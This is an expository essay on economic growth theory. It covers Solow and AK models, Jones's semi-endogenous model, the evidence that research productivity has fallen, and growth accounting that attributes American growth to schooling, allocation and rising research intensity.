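Balanced growth also needs technical progress of a particular kind. In 1961 the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved a theorem about economies in which doubling capital and labour doubles output and the population grows at a constant rate. If output, capital, consumption and investment all rise at constant rates, then those rates must be equal. It must also be possible to describe production along that path as

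Y = F(K, B × L)

where L is the number of workers and B measures the effect of technical progress on their productivity. In other words, technical progress must act as if it multiplied the number of workers.

Saving makes capital grow as fast as output, but the number of workers grows only as fast as the population. Output can keep pace with capital only if effective labour grows at the same rate, so technical progress has to make up the difference between the growth of capital and the growth of the workforce. If technical progress also multiplied the services of every machine, effective capital would grow faster than effective labour, and growth would no longer be balanced.

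The exception is an elasticity of substitution (ε) of exactly 1 between capital and labour, as in the production function used above. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is 1, progress that improves machines has the same effect on output as a suitable amount of progress that improves workers. But most estimates put ε below 1, and the long fall in the relative price of equipment suggests that technical progress has improved capital too. Together, these findings are hard to reconcile with the theorem. Gregory Casey and Ryo Horii showed in 2024 that balanced growth is still possible if production uses a further input for which capital substitutes with an elasticity of 1. This allows steady growth in a wider set of economies, but the condition is still a special one.

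### Models in which the growth rate does change

Diminishing returns to capital are what turn higher saving into a level effect. Solow himself drew a case in which they were too weak to stop growth: an economy so productive and so thrifty that capital per worker rises without limit. In the 1980s, economists made a related case the basis of a theory of growth. They called it the AK model, after its production function

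Y = A × K

in which A is constant and each additional unit of capital adds as much output as the last. Income per person then grows at a rate of

i × A − δ − n

If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, A is 0.4. With the same depreciation and population growth as before, a saving rate of 20 percent gives growth of 8 − 6 = 2 percent a year. Raising the saving rate to 25 percent gives permanent growth of 10 − 6 = 4 percent, so income roughly quadruples in 35 years instead of doubling. The increase in saving doubles the growth rate in this model, whereas in Solow's it raises income by 12 percent.

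Machines and buildings alone run into diminishing returns, so the AK model needs a reason why capital as a whole does not. The usual reason, which Aghion and Howitt explain in their textbook, is that people learn as they install and use new capital, and what they learn raises the productivity of further capital enough to offset the diminishing returns. Another version counts skills as part of capital. In Lucas's model, education drives growth, but it can do so indefinitely only if a given effort always adds the same percentage to people's skills, however skilled they already are. If that percentage shrinks as skills rise, in the way his equation allows, skill growth eventually fades to zero no matter how much time people spend learning.

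A second group of models put research at the centre. Paul Romer published one in 1990, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman followed in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992. Firms in these models pay for research because new products or better versions of old ones earn them profits. The models differ in detail, but Charles Jones reduced their account of technical progress to a single relation:

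growth rate of knowledge = θ × s × L

where s is the share of workers in research, L is the size of the workforce and θ is a constant. A given number of researchers adds the same percentage to knowledge every year, however much is already known. A subsidy that permanently raises the research share therefore permanently raises growth. So does a larger workforce: with the research share unchanged, twice as many workers means twice the growth rate.

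### A test against the American record

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) uses the steady American trend as evidence against both groups of models. An economist in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per capita from 1880 onwards and extended it to 1987 would have overestimated GDP per capita by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent from then until 1987.

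Several statistical tests also suggested that average growth was steady. Over the whole period, the growth rate rose by only 0.013 percentage points a decade. A test for a single lasting change in average growth, at whatever date fitted best, found nothing statistically significant. When growth was unusually fast or slow, only about a quarter of the deviation carried over into the following year. Average growth in 1950–1987 was just 0.1 percentage points higher than in 1880–1929.

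Jones concluded from this that whenever a model implies that a variable has a permanent effect on growth, either that variable has shown no large and lasting change, or changes in other variables have cancelled its effect. He thought such cancelling would be close to miraculous.

Jones tested the AK model against investment data. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on equipment in the United States rose from 4–5 percent of GDP to more than 7 percent, and it rose by similar amounts in France and Germany. In Japan, total investment rose from 16 to 30 percent of GDP. With A at 0.4, that increase should have raised Japan's growth rate by more than 5 percentage points, but growth slowed by an average of almost 0.2 points a year. Japan was catching up after the war, so its growth would have slowed anyway, and the comparison overstates the model's failure. Jones therefore also estimated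 how growth responds over time in fifteen countries, allowing each its own trend. A permanent rise of one percentage point in the investment rate raised growth for less than eight years and left income about 1.1 to 1.2 percent higher.

These estimates favour a level effect, although they do not match Solow's model exactly. The model predicts a gain of 2 percent if the capital share is one third and 1.33 percent if it is one quarter. The response is also too quick. Most of it came in the first year, whereas under the figures used earlier, the model would close only about a quarter of the gap in six years. Booms raise investment and output together, which probably accounts for part of the immediate jump.

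The research models did far worse. The number of American scientists and engineers in R&D grew more than fivefold after 1950, from under 200,000 to almost a million. If TFP growth had been proportional to their number, it would also have risen fivefold. Instead, it showed no clear trend in the United States and Germany and fell in France and Japan. Ideas cross borders, so national figures could be misleading, but Jones noted that research had expanded in all four countries and that combining their figures would not improve the models' fit.

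### How secure is the inference?

The American trend is weaker evidence than the 5 percent forecast error suggests. By Jones's own estimates, the true difference in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 could be anywhere from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. The forecast is also less accurate with the newer figures Jones used in 2016, which show faster growth after 1929 than before. A forecast at the earlier rate would have been 30 percent too low by 2007. Six of the fourteen other rich countries he examined also grew significantly faster after 1950 than before 1929. Five of those six had suffered badly in the war, and Jones attributes their faster growth to rebuilding, a temporary effect that fits Solow's model.

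With such margins, the long-run averages alone cannot rule out a modest growth effect, such as the 1.2 points that a three-point rise in American investment would add in the AK example. They can rule out a fivefold increase in growth, so the case against the first research models hardly depends on how precisely the trend is measured.

The other possibility is that several growth effects did cancel out. Kocherlakota and Yi (1996), in *Is there endogenous long-run growth?*, argued that this had happened with taxes and public capital, such as roads. They used up to 100 years of data for the United States and 160 for the United Kingdom to relate growth to current and past policy. If policies have only level effects, their positive and negative effects on growth in different years should sum to zero. They could usually reject this when they included measures of both taxes and public capital, but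 the results leaned towards level effects when they left one out.

Offsetting changes are more likely here than Jones suggested, because governments use taxes to pay for public capital, so the two tend to rise together. This could also explain why, as Nancy Stokey and Sergio Rebelo observed in 1995, American income tax revenue jumped from 2 to 15 percent of output in the early 1940s without a lasting change in growth. But the evidence for this explanation is limited. In a separate paper that tested seven American policy variables, Kocherlakota and Yi (1996) found that only two, both kinds of non-military public capital, clearly affected output in the long run, and the result for public equipment was not robust. Nobody has found a comparable offset for research. It would have to be something that became steadily more harmful to growth for decades, at just the pace needed to cancel the effect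 of an exponential rise in the number of researchers.

### What Solow's answer leaves open

Solow's model explains fairly well why changes in saving, hours or employment have not moved the long-run growth rate. In the model, that rate depends entirely on technical progress, which the model takes as given. In his 1956 paper, Solow multiplied the production function by a factor that grows at a constant rate, a form he chose because it was especially easy to handle. The model does not determine whether that rate is 2 percent or 5, or explain why it should stay the same for a century.

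Technical progress also comes from people, and far more of them do research now than in 1950. The early research models, which tried to explain technical progress, predicted that growth would speed up as the number of researchers rose. In the same 1995 paper, Jones sketched a way to keep the role of research but avoid that prediction, by assuming that a given number of researchers achieve smaller percentage gains as knowledge accumulates.

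## Why has a growing research workforce not made growth faster?

Jones's idea that a given number of researchers achieve smaller and smaller percentage gains became the basis of semi-endogenous growth theory, which Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom developed further in the late 1990s. In this theory, research is the source of all long-run growth in income per person, but the research workforce must keep expanding for income to grow at a constant rate. The theory therefore implies that the huge increase in research since 1950 kept growth going, whereas earlier models implied that it should have sped growth up.

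### Ideas that everyone can use

A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program at once, and its code has to be written only once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Machines, land and hours of work are rival. Paul Romer built his 1990 research model on this difference and received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018.

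A carmaker can double its output by building a second factory with as many machines and workers as the first. Both factories can use the same design. Doubling the rival inputs, here the machines and workers, is enough to double output, so doubling them and also improving the design more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns.

Income per person depends on the amount of capital per worker, because workers have to share machines. But ideas are nonrival, meaning that everyone can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total number of ideas. More people looking for ideas can therefore make everyone richer. Ideas also cross borders, and Jones warns against applying the theory to single countries. Luxembourg and Singapore grow partly through inventions made elsewhere, and American growth draws on research in Germany, Japan and, increasingly, China.

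### The model step by step

In the simplest version of Jones's model there is no capital and everyone works, either making goods or doing research. Output is

Y = A^σ × (1 − s) × L

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the population and s is research intensity, the share of people in research. The exponent σ measures the returns to ideas: when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, output rises by σ percent. Dividing by the population gives income per person:

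y = A^σ × (1 − s)

The size of the population has dropped out, but the whole stock of ideas remains, because ideas are nonrival.

The number of researchers, R, equals s × L. They add to the stock of ideas according to

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. It is below 1 if rival teams work on the same problem, because doubling the number of researchers then less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find as knowledge grows. If β is zero and λ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, as in the early research models. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers produces a falling growth rate.

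For ideas to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers and the bottom at β times the growth rate of ideas. It follows that

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

(*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same ratio of growth in ideas to growth in research effort to estimate the returns to research on AI algorithms.) When research intensity is constant, the number of researchers grows as fast as the population, at a rate n. Income grows σ times as fast as ideas, so

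growth rate of income per person = (λ × σ / β) × n = γ × n

Here γ is the percentage by which income per person rises in the long run when the research workforce grows by 1 percent. Jones finds a γ of one third consistent with American data, though he stresses that other values are possible. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is then a third of a percent a year, so under the theory most of the actual 2 percent must come from temporary gains.

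Research intensity is missing from the formula for long-run growth. It affects the level of income, which on a balanced growth path is proportional to

(1 − s) × (s × L)^γ

Moving people into research produces more ideas but leaves fewer people making goods. With γ at one third, long-run income is highest when a quarter of the population does research. Going from 1 percent to 25 percent would eventually make income 2.2 times as high, about the same gain as 40 years of growth at 2 percent. Raising the share further would bring no additional gain.

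Improving researchers' skills can't substitute indefinitely for adding more researchers either. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but the next generation, with the same 20 years of education, will be no more productive than this one.

The model takes β as given, so it does not explain why improvements get harder. One possible reason is that people make the easiest discoveries first. Another, the economist Benjamin Jones argued, is that people now have to learn more before they can add anything new. He found that inventors are older than they used to be when they first patent, and that research teams have grown.

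### A boost that lasts for decades

Suppose β is 3 and both λ and σ are 1. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, ideas and income grow by 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers then jumps by 50 percent and resumes growing by 3 percent a year, discoveries at first come 50 percent faster, and growth rises to 1.5 percent. But the difficulty of further progress, A^β, now increases by 4.5 percent a year, faster than the research workforce. Growth therefore slows until it is back at 1 percent, where difficulty and the workforce again increase at the same rate.

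| Years after the jump | Growth of income per person (percent a year) | Income compared with the old path (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.33 | +4.1 |
| 20 | 1.22 | +7.0 |
| 40 | 1.11 | +10.5 |
| 80 | 1.03 | +13.3 |
| Long run | 1.00 | +14.5 |

The long-run gain is the cube root of 1.5. (The table leaves out the small loss of output from people who stop making goods.)

Jones derives a formula for the half-life of such a boost, the time growth takes to move halfway back to its long-run rate:

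half-life = ln((g₀ + g) / g₀) / (β × g)

where g₀ is the growth rate of ideas at the start, g is their long-run growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the half-life is 17 years. Jones calculates it for a long-run rate of 1 percent, roughly the average growth of American TFP over the last half century.

| β | Half-life starting from 2 percent growth (years) | Half-life starting from 4 percent growth (years) |
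|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 112 |
| 1 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |

Fast growth fades sooner because it adds to knowledge, and so to the difficulty of further progress, more quickly.

If β were as low as 0.2, the difference between a level effect and a growth effect would hardly matter in practice, because a single expansion of research would raise growth for centuries. Increasing the number of researchers by 50 percent would eventually make the stock of ideas more than seven times as large. If β is about 3, a single expansion loses much of its effect on growth within a generation. But research intensity, like the investment rate in Solow's model, can also rise year after year. While it rises at a steady percentage rate, income grows at a constant rate above γ × n.

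### Measuring the productivity of research

The size of β is therefore crucial. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether it is zero. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If β is zero, this ratio should stay constant over time.

They measured research effort in "effective researchers" rather than headcount. In most cases, they divided R&D spending by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on R&D when scientists earn $20,000 and $80 million when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. The method also counts equipment and materials,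 and it gives less weight to researchers who earn less, presumably because they are less talented.

The table gives the main results from the 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. A few figures changed in the published version. After each 1 percent improvement, research effort must rise by roughly β percent to keep the growth rate constant.

| | Period | Rise in research effort (times) | Fall in research productivity (times) | β |
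|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Company sales | 3 decades from 1980 | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |

For the whole economy, research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort, which is estimated from investment in intellectual property products. Most of the fall in research productivity reflects the 23-fold rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. Research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the United States has had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. The size of the fall is uncertain because the investment figures cover more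 than research and firms may now record more of the research they do.

Chip density is a cleaner case. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. That pace held steady for over four decades, but each doubling took more work than the last. Bloom and colleagues added up R&D at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers, and found that research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level. Other ways of assigning research to chips gave multiples between 8 and 26.

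The chip sector has the lowest β of all. Chips became roughly three million times denser over the period, while doubling their density again became only 18 times harder. Research productivity still fell quickly because chip research expanded so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the extra research was worth its rising cost because better chips were useful in so many industries.

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. The table counts only research on better seeds. If research on protecting crops from pests and weeds is included, research effort rose much less, by a factor of 1.7 to 7.3. By this broader measure, research productivity still fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but rose for cotton.

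In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research by the number of publications or clinical trials and progress by years of life saved. For heart disease, years saved per trial fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011. For cancer, years saved per trial fell nearly fivefold between 1975 and 2006, but years saved per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2. Cancer research had become more productive until the mid-1980s, so a field's research productivity can rise before it falls. Pharmaceutical research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the yearly number of new drugs showed little trend.

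The company data cover publicly traded American firms that report R&D. Research productivity fell in the large majority of them and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent. These data are the weakest part of the evidence, because sales change for many reasons besides new ideas. A young company that grows fast in one decade will usually grow more slowly in the next, regardless of its research. The main sample also left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues put these decades back and counted their growth as 1 percent a year, research productivity still fell about eightfold over three decades.

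### What counts as an improvement?

Many critics accept these figures but object to how Bloom and colleagues measured progress. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Clancy gives the example of corn. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. As yields grew, that yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Ideas therefore became harder to find if progress is measured in percentage growth, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, but not if it is measured in bushels.

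In the model, if β is 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which is the additive growth that Philippon described. A critic who prefers absolute gains would therefore say that ideas are getting harder to find only if β is above 1. By that standard, ideas are not getting harder to find in chips, since each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971, but they are in the economy as a whole. Philippon found that American TFP has risen by roughly equal steps since 1947, while the number of American researchers grew fivefold after 1950, so the absolute gain per researcher has fallen a long way.

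Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper. That is the question that matters for explaining a steady growth rate.

Other critics doubt that the chosen measures capture progress. Henry Kressel points out that chips have improved in ways other than density, such as energy efficiency. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that progress comes mainly from new technologies, such as the car, rather than from improving old ones, such as by breeding faster horses. Each technology could then run into diminishing returns while research as a whole stayed equally productive. The reply is that research productivity has also fallen by broader measures, which should pick up new technologies. Years of life saved include the benefits of any new kind of treatment, and TFP includes those of any new industry. TFP is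 an imperfect measure of technology, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to hide constant research productivity.

### Have economists measured research correctly?

Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, so λ is 1. The true figure is probably lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort in a single year would make progress only about 30 times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.74. Bloom and colleagues argue that a lower λ would make the decline in research productivity smaller but would not reverse it. Even with λ at one half, the 23-fold rise in American research effort would count as nearly fivefold, and research productivity would still have fallen more than eightfold. But the estimate of β would be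 about half as large, which would make transitions longer.

Research in one field can also help another. Advances in materials science, for example, may improve chips. Such help could explain a decline in research productivity only if it had been greater in the early years, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was. They are more concerned that the early data may miss some research. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the chip research they counted in 1971, so including firms that later disappeared makes a great difference.

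Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth in the same period or the next few years, and they assume that the benefits of research last forever. Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this doesn't fit agriculture. A new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread, and it may later lose its value as pests adapt or better varieties replace it. Alston and Pardey therefore relate productivity to a stock of useful knowledge, which past research adds to and obsolescence reduces.

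The number of scientists breeding wheat in the United States has stayed at around 200 since 1970, yet the number of new varieties reaching farms each year rose from about 8 in the mid-1950s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. By this count, breeders have become more productive. But wheat yields rose by roughly constant amounts, so their percentage growth slowed. Part of the breeders' work is replacing varieties that no longer resist disease, which keeps yields from falling but does not raise them.

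The disagreement is mainly about why research productivity has fallen. Alston and Pardey repeated the calculation for the whole economy with their own data and found that growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, almost the same as Bloom's figure. In their model, constant research spending eventually produces no growth, because new knowledge only replaces what becomes obsolete. If research grows at a constant rate, the stock of knowledge grows at the same rate, and productivity grows at a fixed fraction of that rate. Jones's model has the same relation between research and long-run growth, with γ as the fraction. Obsolescence would explain why growth needs ever more research even if scientists are as good at finding ideas as ever.

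### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to separate the discovery of ideas from their effect on the economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, and found that patents per dollar of R&D have risen. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent by the 2010s. Patents per dollar fell among publicly listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

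Fort and colleagues found two pieces of evidence that patents haven't become more numerous just because firms now patent smaller ideas. Breakthrough patents, which they define as those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also became more common per dollar of R&D. The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. At firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The part of firms' growth that declined after the early 1990s was the part their own patents do not explain.

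These results weaken the claim that researchers have become worse at producing ideas, but they are less damaging to the semi-endogenous model. Fort and colleagues note that more R&D predicts more new patents each year, which is not the same as faster percentage growth in the stock of patents. If every researcher produced a constant number of equally useful patents, which is the case where β is 1, each new patent would still add a smaller percentage to a larger stock. Their finding that the stock of American patents has grown faster in recent decades is harder to reconcile with the model, although the growth rate has varied widely over the past century. Patents also cover only some ideas, and nobody knows whether the rest have followed the same trend.

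If firms still find ideas, something else must be limiting growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points to markets. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but more productive firms gained market share less readily. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates trace a similar loss of dynamism to lagging firms that fail to catch up with the leaders. Fort and colleagues likewise suspect that firms benefit less from one another's ideas than they used to.

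Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. In American manufacturing, the effect of a firm's R&D on its output rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but rivals' research also became more effective, so each innovation lost its value sooner. Ando and colleagues conclude that this faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful R&D and reduces its contribution to productivity growth. Much of what one firm gains from research may therefore come at the expense of another, and the economy grows by less than the firms' own returns suggest.

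Weaker competition or faster obsolescence could help explain why growth has been slow since the early 2000s, but they are much less able to explain why it did not speed up over the whole century. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the decline therefore happened before the new data begin or soon after.

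## Was steady growth the sum of temporary gains?

If the semi-endogenous model is right, most of America's 2 percent growth came from sources that raise income only for a time, such as longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. Economists measure these sources with growth accounting, which splits past growth into the contributions of separate inputs. In their classic studies of the 1950s and 1960s, Robert Solow and Edward Denison left total factor productivity (TFP) as an unexplained remainder. Jones uses the semi-endogenous model to divide up that remainder too.

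### How the accounting works

The calculation starts from a production function with a few more terms than before:

Y = K^α × (A × M × h × G)^(1−α)

Here K is capital, A is the stock of ideas, h is skill per worker and G is the number of workers who make goods. M measures how well the economy allocates people and capital. It equals 1 when no rearrangement could raise output, and is lower when, for example, discrimination keeps talented people out of the jobs they would do best. TFP is A × M. Because TFP multiplies only labour in this version of the production function, its growth rate is 1.5 times as high as in the standard one.

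Dividing both sides by Y^α, solving for Y and then dividing by the population gives income per person:

y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × ℓ × (1 − s) × M × A

where ℓ is the share of the population in work and s is the share of workers in research. When growth rates are constant, the model makes A proportional to (s × L)^γ, where L is the number of workers. The growth rates of terms that multiply each other add up, so growth in income per person is the sum of

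- α/(1−α) × growth of the capital-output ratio K/Y
- growth of skill per worker, h
- growth of the employed share, ℓ
- growth of the share of workers making goods, 1 − s
- growth of M, from better allocation
- γ × growth of research intensity, s
- γ × growth of the workforce, L

Better ideas lead firms to add machines. Growth accounting that measures capital relative to output attributes the resulting growth to the ideas, whereas using capital per worker would attribute part of it to the machines.

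Only the last term can stay above zero forever, because M cannot exceed 1, and the capital-output ratio, schooling and the shares of people in work and in research must eventually level off.

### Where the 2 percent came from

Jones applied this formula in 2022 to American growth since the 1950s.

| Source | Contribution (percentage points a year) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 0 | It has hardly changed |
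| Schooling | 0.5 | Almost one more year per decade, each adding 5 to 7 percent to output per worker |
| Employment | 0.2 | The employed share rose from about 55 to 62 percent as women took paid jobs |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Research on falling discrimination |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | What is left over |
| Population | 0.3 | Workforce growth of 1 percent a year times a γ of one third |
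| Total | 2.0 | |

So few people do research that changes in the share of workers making goods can be ignored. Subtracting the contributions of schooling and employment from the 2.0 percent growth in GDP per capita leaves 1.3 percent for TFP, and subtracting better allocation leaves 1.0 percent for ideas. Population growth explains a third of that, so rising research intensity must explain the rest. Schooling, employment, allocation and research intensity together therefore account for more than 80 percent of growth, and none of them can keep rising forever.

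Two earlier studies found a similar split in slightly different ways. Jones's 2002 paper studied output per hour from 1950 to 1993. He counted researchers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain because he thought American growth draws on ideas from all five. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the period to 2007.

| | Jones, 2002 | Fernald and Jones, 2014 | Jones, 2022 |
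|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–1993 | 1950–2007 | Since the 1950s |
| Growth explained | Output per hour, 2.0 | Output per hour, 2.0 | GDP per capita, 2.0 |
| Schooling and skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Employment | – | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation | – | – | 0.3 |
| Research intensity | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population or workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| γ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The 2002 estimate for schooling is higher mainly because Jones assumed that each year of school raises output per worker by 7 percent. Fernald and Jones used an index of labour quality that also reflects demographic change and grows more slowly. Neither study had a term for better allocation, so their figures for research include any gains from it. The 2022 breakdown also has no term for working hours. Hours per worker fell by about 0.2 percent a year, roughly cancelling the gain from higher employment, and the TFP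 figure includes that loss.

### What would remain

If only the contribution of population growth remained, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take more than 200 years to double instead of 35. Jones expects this slowdown "unless something dramatic changes", but it would be gradual. In the 2002 paper, Jones calculated that if research intensity had stopped rising in 1950, TFP fifty years later would have been between 17 and 32 percent below its trend, depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

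Schooling is the source of growth that has most clearly begun to weaken. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and about a third complete a four-year college degree, and Jones finds that both shares have been level since the 1990s. Once average schooling in the workforce stops rising too, growth will be a quarter lower than its old rate unless another source makes up the difference.

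Research employment has also grown more slowly. In the data Jones used in 2022, the number of American researchers rose by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If the American slowdown were permanent, the model implies that long-run growth in GDP per capita would also fall by 38 percent. If China and Russia are included with the OECD, growth in the number of researchers slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. But it is unclear how much of China's research in those years produced ideas new to the world.

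BMFTR's *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from the German research ministry, gives a more recent, revised OECD series. In it, American research employment grew by only 1.7 percent a year from 2003 to 2018, then by 3.9 percent a year to reach 1.68 million in 2022. Growth over the whole period averaged 2.2 percent a year, close to Jones's figure. Some of the recent acceleration may come from changes in counting, since complete official data begin only in 2022 and the earlier totals are at least partly OECD estimates.

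Research intensity has not levelled off. Researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024 (OECD 2026). The newest American indicators are weaker, but they cover only one year, which is too short to establish a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of working scientists fell from 941,000 to 921,000 during 2025, the first net loss in a decade, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. The US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9 percent after inflation in the same year (OECD 2026).

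If the share of workers in research kept growing by 2 percent a year from its present level of about 1 percent, it would take more than 150 years to reach 25 percent, the level at which long-run income peaks in Jones's simple model. But the share could stop rising well before then, just as schooling stopped rising long before it reached any limit set by lifespan.

### How firm are the numbers?

Jones did not measure the γ of one third in the 2022 breakdown. He had one estimate, the 1.0 percent growth in ideas, for two unknowns, γ and the growth of research intensity, so choosing a value for one determines the other. The table shows the γ implied by other growth rates of research intensity.

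| Past growth of research intensity (percent a year) | Implied γ | Long-run growth if population grows 1 percent a year | Long-run growth if population grows 0.5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3.6 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The last row uses the growth rate that Jones measured for the five countries between 1950 and 1993. For the United States alone, CEIC's *United States Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, which republishes OECD data, reports 5.1 researchers per thousand people employed in 1981 and 10.6 in 2021. This is an increase of 1.8 percent a year, close to the 2 percent Jones obtained as a remainder. Even if research intensity had never risen, long-run growth would be 1 percent, half the historical rate. The prediction of a slowdown is therefore much better supported than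 the figure of 0.3 percent.

Another doubt is that official statistics miss some research. Jones notes that the American definition leaves out the work behind new consumer products such as fruit drinks, and probably also left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, because it emphasises work that requires a four-year degree. Science, engineering and computing professionals make up about 7 percent of employment in the OECD, several times the share of researchers, and some of them surely develop new ideas without counting as researchers. Because the accounting uses only growth rates, these omissions matter only if the fraction missed changed over time. If better recording explains part of the measured increase, the true rise in research intensity was smaller. When Jones assumed a rise half as fast as measured, he found that schooling and research intensity still explained 75 percent of growth.

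The estimate for better allocation is even rougher. Jones "penciled in" 0.3 points from a study by Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, who measured the gains as American women and Black Americans entered occupations that had been largely closed to them. But Bils, Klenow and Ruane found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, although at least two thirds of that decline may be measurement error. Even if allocation had not improved at all, ideas would account for 1.3 points, γ would be about 0.43, and the forecast for long-run growth would rise only to 0.4 percent.

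The schooling estimate assumes that the pay gap between people with more and less education measures what education adds to output. It may also overstate the growth in skills if young people now learn at school what earlier generations learned at work.

An older method, which treats R&D as a kind of capital, provides a separate check on the research figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used it to estimate that R&D added only about 0.2 points a year to growth, compared with 1.3 from researchers in the 2002 breakdown. Jones traces most of the gap to two choices in this older work. Many of the studies excluded federally funded research, and the bureau assumed that R&D loses almost 9 percent of its value each year. Without those choices, the usual estimates of R&D's return to society imply a contribution of 0.6 to 1.9 points, measured in the units Jones uses. His figure of 1.3 falls within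 that range, though the range is wide.

None of this tests the semi-endogenous theory, because the accounting assumes the theory is true. If a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth, the same data would give no reason to expect a slowdown when research intensity levels off. The forecast also assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Fernald and Jones suggest that discovery could instead become easier beyond some point, come in waves, or stop because nothing is left to find.

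### Why would temporary gains add up to a steady rate?

Temporary boosts normally fade, so an economy that depends on them should grow more and more slowly. Yet American GDP per capita grew at a steady rate for most of the last century. Some sources of growth may have happened to strengthen just as others weakened, but Jones considers that an "amazing coincidence." He prefers a simpler explanation, which he calls a constant growth path. Schooling rose by about the same amount each decade and research intensity by about the same percentage each year, so each contributed steadily to growth, and no source had to make up for another's decline.

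Jones checked this by doing the accounting twice for 1950–1993, once using only the changes between the first and last years, and once assuming that every input grew at a constant rate. Both times, he attributed at least 80 percent of growth to schooling and ideas beyond what population growth could sustain. The agreement shows that constant growth is a fair approximation for those four decades. But he took the paths of schooling and research from the data, so he did not explain why they rose so evenly.

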